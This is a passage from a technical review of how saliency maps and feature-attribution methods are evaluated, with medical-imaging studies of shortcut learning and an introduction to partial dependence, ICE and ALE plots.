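Here σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If a method returned pure noise, σ_AB and the similarity would both be about 0, so the method would get an almost perfect result even though its maps explain nothing. Gradient maps are noisy, which may account for part of their good results.

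Binder and colleagues also showed that a partly randomized network can behave much like the original. In ResNet-34, which has skip connections that copy signals past a layer unchanged, randomizing one layer left the scores for the 1,000 classes clearly correlated with their old values. A faithful map should then also stay similar to the original map. If the lower layers don't respond to some part of the image, randomizing the layers above them can't make the network use that part.

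These problems matter because other tests can give the opposite result. When Binder and colleagues covered the regions that each map ranked highest and measured how far the model's output fell, guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients. They recommend using randomization only as a pass-or-fail check, not to rank the methods that pass. Given Yona and Greenfeld's experiments, a method that fails should also be tested on another task before anyone discards it.

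Researchers still use the test, but more cautiously. *Playing the network backward* (2026) keeps two similarity measures but leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' work. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats the test as a complementary diagnostic.

### Deletion, insertion and retraining

Deletion and insertion tests leave the model alone and change the image. In a deletion test, the software removes regions in order of their attributions, highest first, and records the model's score after each step. If the map is faithful, the score should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from an empty image and adds the highest-ranked regions first, so the score should rise quickly. The usual summary is the area under the resulting curve, which *LAYER* (2025), a study of images of low back pain, calculates as follows:

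area = (1/K) × Σₖ ½ (sₖ₋₁ + sₖ), for k = 1 to K

K is the number of steps and sₖ is the score after step k. A low area is good for deletion and a high one for insertion.

Suppose a model gives an X-ray a pneumonia probability of 0.9, and the image is divided into four equal regions (the numbers are invented). One map ranks the decisive region first. Deleting the regions in that order lowers the probability to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the area under the curve of probability against fraction deleted is 0.275. Another map ranks the same region last. The probabilities are then 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, and the area is 0.725. The first map scores better because a smaller area is better on this test.

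Because deleted regions stay deleted, deletion can also reveal a pair of regions when either alone is enough to maintain the model's output, as in the two-patch example min(1, x₁ + x₂). But it uses only the order of the regions. Multiplying every attribution by 100 leaves the area under the deletion curve unchanged, so a good result doesn't show that the sizes of the attributions can be trusted.

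The harder problem is what to put in place of a removed region. Gu and colleagues write the altered image as:

x_S = m × x + (1 − m) × x₀

m is 1 for each pixel that is kept and 0 for each pixel that is replaced, x is the original image, and x₀ is the replacement. If x₀ is black, the model receives an X-ray with black squares in it, which is unlike anything in its training data. If its score falls, the deletion curve doesn't show whether the squares covered the evidence or the model handles such unusual images poorly.

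One remedy is to retrain. Poolpol and colleagues describe a benchmark by Hooker and colleagues that removes the highest-ranked pixels and trains a new model on the altered images. Because the new model has been trained on images with blanks, a drop in accuracy suggests that the removed pixels carried useful information. Several attribution methods did about as well as a random ranking. Retraining takes a lot of computation, and it produces a different model, which can learn to use evidence that the original did not use. The benchmark is therefore better for finding where the data contain information than for checking a map of one particular model.

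Another remedy is to use a less jarring replacement. Binder and colleagues used patches from a blurred copy of the image, which keep the colours but lose the texture. Poolpol and colleagues mention ROAD, a method that tries to keep the altered image close to the training data. None of these replacements is neutral, and Binder and colleagues acknowledge that different replacements give different measurements.

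Some newer methods also search directly for regions that do well on the insertion and deletion tests. Gu and colleagues report that these methods get the best results on both, and in one of their examples a better starting point for the search raised the area under the insertion curve from 0.772 to 0.889. The tests are not an independent check on these methods, because the search has already tried many masked images and kept the best, and the tests use the same kind of masking.

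### A test on breast MRI

Poolpol and colleagues measured how much the choice of replacement matters on medical images. They used the public ODELIA dataset, which has 1,022 MRI scans of single breasts, each labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They used 792 scans for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. Their model was a transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches and uses attention weights to set how the patches influence one another.

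The model was only moderately accurate, with 57% of test cases classified correctly and an AUC of 0.81 for malignant lesions. This does not invalidate the study, because a saliency map can be faithful to a poor model, but the methods might compare differently on a more accurate model.

The study covered seven methods. Two, last-layer attention and attention rollout, use only the attention weights, so their maps are the same whichever class the user asks about. The other five use gradients and can produce a separate map for each class. They include Grad-CAM, HiResCAM (a version of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients), and two methods that combine attention with gradients, Grad-SAM and gradient attention rollout.

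Poolpol and colleagues removed patches in steps of 5%, in four ways. Two filled the patches with fixed values, "black" and "white", that were well outside the range of the test scans. The third used the lowest value in each scan. The fourth, attention masking, left the patches unfilled and excluded them from the transformer's calculations. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, for four of the class-specific methods and for a random order of patches.

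| Order of removal | Black | White | Lowest value in scan | Attention masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best method beats a random order by only 0.009, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. The best methods beat random by 0.176 on the same model when the test uses attention masking instead. The lead is probably smaller with black patches because they disrupt the model wherever they are. The random order's area of 0.355 is close to one third, the average confidence of a model that can't tell three classes apart.

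Poolpol and colleagues say that fixed values in general make the methods look similar to random removal, but their figures show this only for black patches. With white patches, Grad-CAM's area was 0.332, compared with 0.409 for a random order, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap.

They also conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement, but the table supports a weaker claim. Gradient attention rollout and Grad-CAM are the best two of the four methods in every column, and HiResCAM is last. Gradient attention rollout leads with black patches, Grad-CAM leads with white patches and with the lowest value, and the two tie with attention masking. Their confidence intervals overlap in every column, so the change of leader could be chance. The apparent size of the benefit changes more than the ranking does.

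The methods rank differently on deletion and insertion. With attention masking, HiResCAM and Grad-SAM have nearly the same deletion area, but HiResCAM has the higher insertion area, 0.583 against 0.525. Over the first 30% of patches alone, gradient attention rollout is slightly ahead of Grad-CAM in deletion, at 0.110 against 0.117, while Grad-CAM has the better insertion results.

To compare all seven methods fairly, Poolpol and colleagues also made versions of the gradient-based maps that average over the three classes. Averaging raised Grad-CAM's deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than last-layer attention's 0.407 and close to the 0.512 of a random order. Ordinary Grad-CAM therefore scored better than last-layer attention mostly because its map was specific to the class in question.

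Little of this was visible in the pictures. In the malignant case shown in the study, all the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion, although their areas differed considerably. In scans without a lesion, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout produced noticeably different maps but had similar areas.

### Disagreement between methods

Methods often rank the same features differently for the same prediction. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks in "The Disagreement Problem" and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between the methods' rankings.

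If a bank's model flags a transaction, one method might rank the reasons as amount, country, time, merchant and device, while another ranks them as time, country, amount, device and merchant. The rank correlation between these lists is 0.5. A fraud analyst would check the amount first with one list and the time first with the other. Half of the comparisons that Krishna and colleagues made showed less agreement than these two lists.

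Some of the disagreement between saliency methods is legitimate, because they measure different things and use different baselines. It is still a practical problem for anyone who treats a map as the explanation of a prediction. Averaging several maps or trusting only the regions they share doesn't solve it, because two methods that both behave like edge detectors will agree closely without reflecting the model.

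Faithfulness tests can't always settle which saliency method is best, since Binder and colleagues' randomization and occlusion tests favoured different ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also notes that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. Comparisons should therefore start with what the user wants to know about the model.

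### The impossibility theorem

People often ask what a model would do if one feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that a large group of methods cannot be used to answer this reliably.

The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the average baseline output. It is linear if each feature in a model that sums separate functions, one per feature, gets the attribution its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

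There are also two assumptions:

- The feature can take a continuous range of values around the case, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. A black baseline image normally satisfies this.
- The class of possible models is rich enough. It must include models that behave in any way the user wants to consider near the case and follow simple connected straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this.

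Now suppose that an analyst wants to know whether the score rises or falls when the feature increases slightly, and decides by some rule that uses only the attributions. Let specificity be the rule's chance of being right about a rising model, and sensitivity its chance of being right about a falling one, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

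A coin flip already achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. No rule based on these attributions can guarantee anything better.

For example, suppose a model predicts risk from heart rate alone. The predicted risk is 0.1 at the baseline of 70 beats per minute and 0.4 at the patient's heart rate of 120, so by completeness heart rate must get an attribution of +0.3. In one such model, the risk climbs steadily from 70 to 120 and beyond, reaching 0.43 at 125. In another, it climbs to 0.5 at 110 and then falls by 0.01 per beat, reaching 0.35 at 125. The attribution is +0.3 in both models. It correctly describes the difference from the baseline but doesn't show whether the predicted risk would rise or fall if the patient's heart rate increased from 120.

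With many features, it is even easier for models to have the same attributions but behave differently near the case. So a positive attribution doesn't mean that increasing the feature would raise the score, and an attribution of zero doesn't mean that the model ignores the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival result. The theorem shows that this inference isn't valid in general.

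The guarantee fails for worst-case models, but attributions might be more reliable for the models that people actually train. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained 10 networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and compared the model's real response with the response inferred from the attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but every method was close to guessing on images.

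The image result is limited because each feature was a single pixel and the test used only a sample of 10 pixels, whereas a radiologist looks at regions. A similar failure is plausible for whole regions, since the theorem extends to groups of features, but these experiments did not measure it.

For a linear model, most of these methods still correctly identify how each feature affects the output. The plain gradient reliably shows whether the model responds to a small enough change in a feature. The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient, because the gradient lacks completeness. Attributions can also describe how a prediction differs from the baseline, if that is what the user wants to know.

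For other questions, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest changing the feature and running the model again. Suppose the output can't change faster than a known rate L, and the user wants to detect any response larger than ε when a feature changes by up to δ. With n random trials, the test never raises a false alarm, and its chance of detecting a real response is at least:

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs of the model give a 92% chance for one feature. The number of runs needed grows exponentially when features can act together. With the same settings, reaching a chance of over 90% for 10 pixels of a watermark takes roughly 20,000 runs.

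A reviewer who already suspects a particular marker needs far fewer runs of the model. Each marker swap by DeGrave and colleagues required only one more. Swapping a marker directly measures its effect but can't reveal a shortcut that nobody thought to test.

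## Whether saliency maps locate the finding and expose wrong predictions

People expect the saliency map beside an X-ray to mark the disease, and they expect a map in the wrong place to mean that the prediction is wrong. Either expectation can fail without the other. A model that recognizes a collapsed lung by the chest tube makes a correct prediction, but its map highlights the tube. When a model mistakes a nipple shadow for a nodule, the map highlights a plausible spot inside the lung even though the prediction is wrong.

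In *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019), saliency maps suggested that one skin-cancer classifier had learned to use the dark corners of the photographs. The paper warned that a map highlighting the lesion doesn't justify a prediction, but suggested that a map clearly highlighting an irrelevant region could be a sign that the prediction should be ignored. Even this cautious claim holds only if maps are misplaced more often for wrong predictions than for correct ones.

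### Locating the finding

In 2022 a team led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta published a benchmark of seven saliency methods on chest X-rays. The methods were Grad-CAM and two relatives (Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM), integrated gradients, occlusion, and two methods that pass the score backwards through the network and divide it among the pixels (DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation). According to a summary by Harvard Medical School, the heatmaps consistently did worse than radiologists at spotting disease.

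The team used 668 X-rays from Stanford and ten findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and their outlines served as the reference. Experts don't agree perfectly about such outlines, so three other radiologists outlined the same findings to provide a human benchmark. The team then scored maps and radiologists on two measures:

- Intersection over union is the area that two outlines share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. If a radiologist outlines 20 cm² and the map highlights 40 cm², including 15 of the radiologist's 20, the result is 15/45 = 0.33.
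- The hit rate is the share of findings for which the strongest pixel of the map lies inside the reference outline. Radiologists marked a single point for this comparison. The map in the example could still score a hit.

Grad-CAM did best of the seven saliency methods, but averaged over the ten findings, its intersection over union was still 24% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29% lower. The gap was largest for lung lesions, where its intersection over union was 76% lower and its hit rate 66% lower. Grad-CAM generally did worst on small findings and those with complicated outlines. Its coarse grid probably explains much of this.

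The maps were also poor at locating tubes, pacemakers and other devices. The model detected these almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.969, but the map's strongest pixel fell on the device in only 36% of cases. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, the maps overlapped the reference more than the radiologists did, perhaps because experts disagree about where such areas end. However, the maps' hit rate was not significantly higher than the radiologists' for any finding.

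A low score on the benchmark doesn't show whether the model or the saliency map was at fault. The model may have used the wrong part of the image, in which case a faithful map should miss the finding. Or the model may have used the right part and the map misrepresented it, in which case a hospital that trusted the map would reject a sound model.

Chapagai and colleagues repeated the comparison with newly trained models on 520 findings from the same benchmark. The peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference outline for 57.5% of findings with a convolutional network and 38.1% with a vision transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. Results again varied widely by finding. In X-rays from the hospital that supplied the training data, the convolutional network's maps peaked inside the outline for 96.4% of enlarged hearts. But the heart is large and always in roughly the same place,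 so a map that peaks near the middle of the chest will often fall inside the outline regardless of what the model based its prediction on. In X-rays from Hanoi, the same network's maps peaked inside the outline for only 5.3% of cases of pleural thickening, which usually forms a thin band along the edge of the lung.

### Warning of wrong predictions

The 2022 team scored localization only where the finding was present, to avoid penalizing maps for the model's mistakes. That makes sense for localization, but it doesn't test whether a map can reveal a mistake. Chapagai and colleagues tested this directly. They trained both networks on NIH X-rays and ran them on 25,554 others: 21,834 from the NIH, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. They counted each pair of an X-ray and a possible finding as one decision, with 12 findings per X-ray (eight at Stanford), for a total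 of 303,768 decisions per model.

A false alarm has no finding for the map to hit, so the hit rate can't detect one. A hospital would also need a warning that it can compute without knowing the right answer. Chapagai and colleagues used a measure that they call anatomical enrichment:

E = (share of the attribution inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the region covers)

Software outlined the lungs and heart, and the chest region is the area around them with a small margin. E is the region's share of the attribution divided by its share of the image. If the region covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the attribution, E is 1.5. An evenly spread map has an E of 1. Dividing by the region's size adjusts for differences in how hospitals frame the chest.

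If misplaced maps revealed errors, correct positive calls would have a higher E than wrong ones. The AUC in the table below is the chance that a randomly chosen correct call scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means the measure does no better than chance at telling them apart. Confidence is the distance between the model's score and its cut-off.

| Network and site | AUC of confidence | AUC of enrichment | Change from adding enrichment to a confidence-based detector |
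| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| Convolutional, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Convolutional, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.000 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

Enrichment was close to useless for spotting wrong calls except with the convolutional network in Hanoi, and even there confidence did better. It failed because wrong calls looked as plausible as correct ones. For the convolutional network, the median E was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and wrong calls at every site, and fewer than 3% of calls fell below 1. Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false alarm comes from strong evidence for the finding, and that this evidence lies in the chest, as it does for a real finding.

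The last column concerns a combined detector, a logistic regression that uses the model's confidence and whether its prediction stays the same when the X-ray is mirrored. Chapagai and colleagues fitted it on half of the NIH test patients, with and without enrichment as a third signal, and tested both versions on the other half and at the other hospitals. For positive calls, the largest gain from adding enrichment was 0.005. The confidence intervals exclude a gain above 0.011 at any site, for both false alarms and missed findings.

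The convolutional network's confidence did not identify errors very well either. In Hanoi, keeping only the more confident half of its positive calls lowered the share that were false alarms from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it to 50%.

### Why the relation reversed between hospitals

Adding enrichment made the convolutional network's error detector worse on the Hanoi data. Among NIH predictions with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were wrong slightly more often, so the regression gave enrichment a small negative weight. In the Hanoi data, concentrated maps were associated with correct predictions, so the weight had the wrong sign. Enrichment computed from LIME and SHAP maps shifted in the same direction, so the cause isn't specific to Grad-CAM.

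Chapagai and colleagues think that much of the reversal comes from the mix of findings. Maps for an enlarged heart are more concentrated on the chest than maps for infiltration, a hazy patch in the lung (the NIH medians were 1.94 and 1.44). Suppose that each of two hospitals gets 100 positive calls for each finding, and that enrichment says nothing about correctness within either finding (the numbers are invented):

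| | Correct calls, enlarged heart | Correct calls, infiltration | AUC of enrichment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital A | 30 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.45 |
| Hospital B | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

Enrichment only distinguishes hearts from infiltrations, even though it looks like a slight sign of error at hospital A and a good sign of correctness at hospital B. The real data fit this pattern, since the median AUC of enrichment within single findings was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi.

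The labels may also have contributed. Software extracted the NIH labels from radiology reports, so some of the NIH "false alarms" were probably real findings that the labels missed, and their maps would look like those of real findings. In Hanoi, five radiologists agreed on each label. The Hanoi X-rays also used only one view, while the NIH X-rays used two.

A hospital could avoid the reversal by fitting the detector to its own labelled cases. When Chapagai and colleagues did this, enrichment still did not reliably improve detection of false alarms. It did help detect missed findings, raising the AUC by 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the four comparisons outside the NIH. In these cases, a concentrated map was a sign of strong evidence that fell just short of the cut-off.

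They would rather use such labelled cases to adjust the cut-offs. With the NIH cut-off, the convolutional network detected only about 1 of 121 cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at Stanford, a sensitivity of 0.008, although it still ranked X-rays by edema with an AUC of 0.83. A product that draws maps only for positive results would have drawn none for the other 120 cases.

The study's results for single findings are imprecise on the Stanford set, which contained only 10 lesions and 16 collapsed lungs. Chapagai and colleagues did not try saliency methods designed for transformers, and they added the refitted detectors and the analyses by finding after the planned analyses. They also reduced each map to one number. A hot spot over the heart gets a full enrichment score even when the model reports a nodule in the lung, a mismatch a radiologist would notice at once. The study is good evidence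 against an automatic check of this kind, but no human readers took part, so it does not show what a radiologist could do with the same maps.

### Shortcuts that maps helped to find

Saliency maps have a better record of revealing what a model generally relies on than of revealing its individual errors. Shortcuts matter most, and Zech and colleagues showed how a network can come to use a hospital's identity as one. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both halves had the same rate, the network reached an AUC of 0.739 on new X-rays from the same hospitals and 0.732 at a third hospital system, in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the original hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

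The network's data had no field naming the hospital, so the network had to identify the hospital from the image. Heatmaps had shown that the metal token was one clue.

DeGrave and colleagues' maps were useful in the same way. Besides the laterality markers, they highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm and the shoulders. The shoulders tended to reach the upper border in the COVID-19 images and sat slightly lower in the others. To test whether this mattered, the team moved the shoulders in a COVID-negative X-ray up to the top corners. The log odds of COVID-19 rose by 6.57, a roughly 700-fold increase in the odds.

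In both studies, people who understood how hospitals produce X-rays looked at many maps and could compare images from several sources. DeGrave and colleagues also edited the images, which confirmed what the maps had led them to suspect.

### When nobody suspects the shortcut

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens without such a suspicion. They planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs, using a hospital's tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. Each shortcut appeared in only one class. For example, every hand X-ray of a child before puberty might carry the tag.

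They then tested whether each model depended on the planted feature by adding it to images that the model had put in other classes. A model counted as using the shortcut if more than 85% of these images moved to the planted class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

When an image contained the tag, maps from four methods highlighted it. On the hand X-rays, their similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method, as measured by SSIM, the similarity index from the previous section. But the maps also highlighted the tag for normal models, which ignored it, with a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to test the model, as DeGrave and colleagues did, but it doesn't prove that the model uses the tag.

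A reviewer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps for such images did not reveal the shortcut. The maps did not reliably show the blurred-background shortcut even when the image contained the blur.

They also asked 200 people to rate whether dog-breed models should be deployed, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Among those who weren't told about possible shortcuts, the median rating of a model with a shortcut was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. The maps made people more doubtful, but a median of 3, the middle of the scale, is not a rejection. With SmoothGrad, the median was still 3 when participants were warned about the shortcuts. Only an explanation that directly tested named concepts, such as the stripe, lowered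 it to 2.

Lay participants looking at dog photographs differ greatly from radiologists reading X-rays, but even with medical training, people may not be able to use explanations to guard against a model's errors. Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomized study in which explanations did not offset the harm that a systematically biased model did to clinicians' decisions.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute the measurements behind the pessimistic conclusion. On simple images of shapes, they replaced the saliency maps with pure noise and calculated the same similarity scores. The noise scored between 0.965 and 0.996, while ideal maps scored between 0.990 and 1. Because the scores barely separate ideal maps from noise, they can't be used to measure how much information real maps contain.

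A classifier can also be trained to tell from a saliency map whether the model behind it uses a shortcut. With heatmaps, the classifier was right 80% of the time when the shortcut was a small square in the corner, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was noise over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing. It also worked on images without the planted feature, as long as they came from the affected class, where it was right 84% to 90% of the time. The maps therefore contain traces of a shortcut that people often can't see.

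Hospitals can't yet use this as a test. For each shortcut, the classifier had learned from 70 models that used it and 70 that did not, and a reviewer with a single commercial model has no such collection. The shortcut was unknown only in the sense that nobody described it to the classifier. Cardozo et al. and Adebayo et al. disagree about what the maps contain, but agree that people struggle to use the maps to find a shortcut they don't already suspect.

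### Shortcuts that a map cannot show

Some shortcuts have no location. Suppose that a model's score is simply the average brightness of the N pixels in an X-ray:

f(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ xᵢ

The derivative is 1/N for every pixel, so the gradient map is uniform. Integrated gradients with a black baseline give pixel i an attribution of xᵢ/N, so the map is a copy of the X-ray, with bones and heart bright because they are bright in the original. A radiologist who saw this map follow the anatomy could easily conclude that the model had examined the heart.

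Zech and colleagues found a shortcut of this kind at Mount Sinai. The emergency department used scanners from a different manufacturer than the inpatient wards, and its X-rays had inverted colours, with air in white. A network correctly identified the department for all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so the colours could help predict it. The researchers noticed the inversion only when they looked through the X-rays themselves.

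The metal token was only part of the evidence for the hospital. Zech and colleagues divided each X-ray into 49 regions and calculated how strongly each one pointed to the NIH. On average, about 36 of the 49 regions could each identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. To make the token stand out, they had to subtract the average value from each map. Most of the image would still reveal the hospital if the token were cropped out, but a reader of the resulting heatmap might think that cropping would solve the problem.

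Other shortcuts lie on top of the organ that the model is supposed to examine. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) gives the example of chest drains (chest tubes). A drain lies inside the chest, so a map that highlights it would get a full score for anatomical enrichment. A radiologist would be more likely to spot the shortcut if the map were sharp, but a single Grad-CAM cell can cover both the drain and the edge of the lung. Maps may also miss the drain, since their hit rate for devices in the 2022 benchmark was only 36%, even though that model's task was to find them.

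The X-ray view causes a similar problem. The heart looks larger when the X-rays enter from the front of the patient, as they often do when the patient is too ill to stand. Some of DeGrave and colleagues' maps highlighted the outline of the heart, which they attribute to differences in position and view between the data sources. If a model that detects enlarged hearts had learned to recognize the view, its map could look exactly right because it highlighted the heart.

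A map also can't highlight something absent from the image. Zech and colleagues describe a patient who arrives in an emergency department with a collapsed lung and no tube yet. A model that relies on tubes might call this X-ray negative, and the map would have no hot spot over a tube to make the radiologist suspicious.

Finding these shortcuts takes methods that change the whole image or large parts of it. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to redraw COVID-negative X-rays so that they looked positive, and the reverse. They expected this to reveal a wider range of features than saliency maps do, and the redrawn images did differ from the originals in the brightness of their borders as well as in their markers. In *Mask of truth* (2024), Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues covered the clinically relevant parts of chest X-rays and eye photographs and checked whether networks could still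 classify them. If a network still does better than guessing, it must be using something outside the covered area, and the reviewer doesn't need to know in advance what to look for. The test can miss shortcuts inside the covered area, such as a chest drain hidden by a mask over the lungs.

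## Plots of how a prediction changes with one feature

A curve of predicted risk against heart rate shows whether a patient's predicted risk would rise or fall if their heart beat faster, which an attribution of +0.3 for heart rate doesn't show. When features have names and units, as in patient records and bank transactions, an analyst can draw such a curve for each one.

The four common plots of this kind are the partial dependence plot, the individual conditional expectation plot, the accumulated local effects plot, and the shape function of an additive model. A shape function is part of the model, so a reader can recompute predictions from it. The other three plots summarize a model that is too complicated to draw.

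### Partial dependence and individual lines

A partial dependence plot shows the model's average prediction when every case gets the same value of one feature and keeps its other features. In the formula, f is the model, v is that value, rᵢ stands for all the other features of case i, and n is the number of cases:

PD(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(v, rᵢ)

An expert can see from the curve whether the average prediction rises or falls, how much it changes, and where the curve bends. A physician could check, for example, whether the predicted risk starts to climb at the heart rate that would start to worry them.

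Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed drawing the same predictions without averaging them. Their individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot has one line for each case:

ICEᵢ(v) = f(v, rᵢ)

The line for a patient shows what the model would output for that patient at every heart rate. The partial dependence curve is the average of all the lines, so drawing both takes no extra runs of the model.

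If the lines are parallel, the feature has the same effect on every prediction, and the average line describes that effect for everyone. If the lines have different shapes, the effect depends on other features, which is called a feature interaction. Differences in shape can be hard to see when the lines start at different heights, so Goldstein and colleagues also shift them to start from the same point. Colouring the lines by a second feature can show for which cases the prediction rises and for which it falls.

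### When the average hides the cases

Suppose a model predicts the change in a patient's symptoms as f = x₁ × x₂, where x₁ is the dose of a drug. x₂ is +1 for the half of the patients who carry a certain gene variant and −1 for the other half, and the dose doesn't depend on the variant. At a dose of 3, the model predicts +3 for carriers and −3 for everyone else. The average is 0, and the same happens at every dose:

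PD(x₁) = ½ × x₁ + ½ × (−x₁) = 0

The partial dependence curve is flat. A physician who saw only this curve would probably conclude that the model ignores the dose, although the dose affects every prediction. The ICE plot shows two bundles of lines, one with slope +1 and the other with slope −1.

The curve also depends on who is in the data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2018) show in *Model Interpretation* that, for this function, the slope of the partial dependence curve equals the average of x₂. If the same model is used at another hospital where 80% of the patients carry the variant, the average is 0.6 and the curve slopes upwards. At a third hospital, where only 20% carry it, the curve slopes downwards just as steeply.

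Goldstein and colleagues trained a model on 156 patients from a clinical trial of depression treatments, who had received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. They plotted the model's prediction of each patient's depression score after 15 weeks. The partial dependence curve was flat, which suggested that the choice of treatment made no difference. But for individual patients, switching from therapy to the drug changed the predicted score by between −3 and +3 points, almost 20% of the range of scores in the data. The model generally predicted better scores with therapy for married patients and with the drug for unmarried patients.

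These lines describe the model, which may have learned a difference that arose only by chance among the 156 patients. To check this, Goldstein and colleagues created 19 artificial datasets in which the treatment had the same effect on everyone, trained the same kind of model on each, and mixed the real plot with the 19 plots from those models. If the real plot looked like the rest, a viewer would have a 1 in 20 chance of picking it out. They considered the real plot clearly identifiable in the depression trial. For a model of wine quality, the real plot was easy to confuse with one of the artificial ones, so the evidence for an interaction was much weaker.

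### When the average includes impossible people

Partial dependence has another problem when features are correlated. For example, a bank's model might use age and years in work. To calculate the average prediction at age 25, the software sets everyone's age to 25 but keeps their years in work, so the average includes 25-year-olds who have worked for 33 years. The training data included no such person, and nothing in training determined what the model should output for them.

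A small example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose the data contain three customers aged 25, 40 and 55, who all started work at 22. The model has learned this formula (the numbers are invented):

score = age + 0.1 × (years in work − age + 22)²

The part in brackets is zero for all three customers, so each customer's score equals their age. The table shows the scores the software computes for the plot, with the real customers in bold.

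| | Age set to 25 | Age set to 40 | Age set to 55 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer with 3 years in work | **25** | 62.5 | 145 |
| Customer with 18 years in work | 47.5 | **40** | 77.5 |
| Customer with 33 years in work | 115 | 62.5 | **55** |
| Average (partial dependence) | 62.5 | 55 | 92.5 |

The partial dependence curve shows the score falling between ages 25 and 40 and then rising steeply, but the real customers' scores rise steadily between ages 25 and 55. Six of the nine scores in the table belong to people who aren't in the data, and three of those people would have started work at age 7 or before they were born.

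Testing a model's accuracy doesn't reveal whether its partial dependence curves are wrong. In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, Apley and Zhu (2016) generated 50 datasets with two strongly correlated features from a formula they chose, so they knew the correct curves. They trained a neural network on each dataset. The networks predicted about as well as the noise in the data allowed, but many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be of much use. The curves included predictions for combinations of feature values that didn't occur in the data, where the networks had no examples to learn from.

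The ICE plot gives some warning that the model is extrapolating. It draws one line for each customer in the table, and Goldstein and colleagues mark the customer's real value on that line with a dot. The further a stretch of line is from its dot, the less reason there is to trust it. They used these dots on a model that predicted diabetes in 332 people. Its partial dependence curve rose with the thickness of a skin fold on the arm. The highest lines belonged mainly to younger people, and the dots showed that the model was extrapolating when it predicted the effect of a thick skin fold for them. But the dots don't measure how unrealistic a combination of feature values is. A 40-year-old's line may still be reliable at age 45 or already be meaningless there, depending on which other features the model uses.

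### Accumulated local effects

Apley and Zhu's solution is the accumulated local effects (ALE) plot, which moves each case only a short distance from its real value. The software takes these steps:

1. Divide the range of the feature into intervals, usually with about the same number of cases in each.
2. For each case in an interval, run the model with the feature at the upper end of the interval and again at the lower end, and subtract.
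3. Average these differences within the interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right, and shift the whole curve so that its average over the data is zero.

In the formula, z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on are the ends of the intervals, and nₖ is the number of cases in interval k:

ALE(v) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [ f(zₖ, rᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, rᵢ) ] − constant

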